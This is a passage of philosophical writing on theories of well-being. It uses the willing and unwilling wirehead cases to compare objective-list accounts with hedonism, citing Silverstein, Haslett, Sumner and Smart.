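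On such a list, the woman who chose the switch has a lot of one good and very little of the others. She may have made a mistake even though she knew all the facts about the switch and got what she wanted. The woman whom the surgeon forced is worse off still, because she also lost the control over her life that the first woman exercised at least when she chose the switch. A list can therefore explain why we pity the willing wirehead and why we pity the unwilling one more.

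Whether the willing wirehead has a bad life overall depends on how much each good counts. Suppose that 10 hedons an hour are worth 1 point and a full set of the other goods is worth 15. The gardener, with his 5 hedons and all the other goods, scores 15.5. The wirehead scores 10 from her 100 hedons, but she would score 20 if the switch gave her 200. To avoid ranking her life above the gardener's when the switch is strong enough, the theorist would have to say that extra pleasure counts for less and less, or that no amount of pleasure can replace a friend.

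Silverstein quotes D. W. Haslett, who asks why something that could make no difference to any of our experiences should make us worse off. The case of the two women tests this, because they feel exactly the same once the current is on. A defender of the list might point out, as Sumner does, that people are hurt and angry when they discover their achievements or friendships were a sham, which suggests that they cared about more than how things seemed. Silverstein would answer that their reaction shows what they cared about, not what was good for them.

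A list theorist can accept the switch itself. In Smart's story, the evening operator can still have friends, learn Italian and look after his children. If he keeps these goods and adds a few hours of intense pleasure, the list theorist may judge his life better than either the gardener's or the full-time wirehead's.
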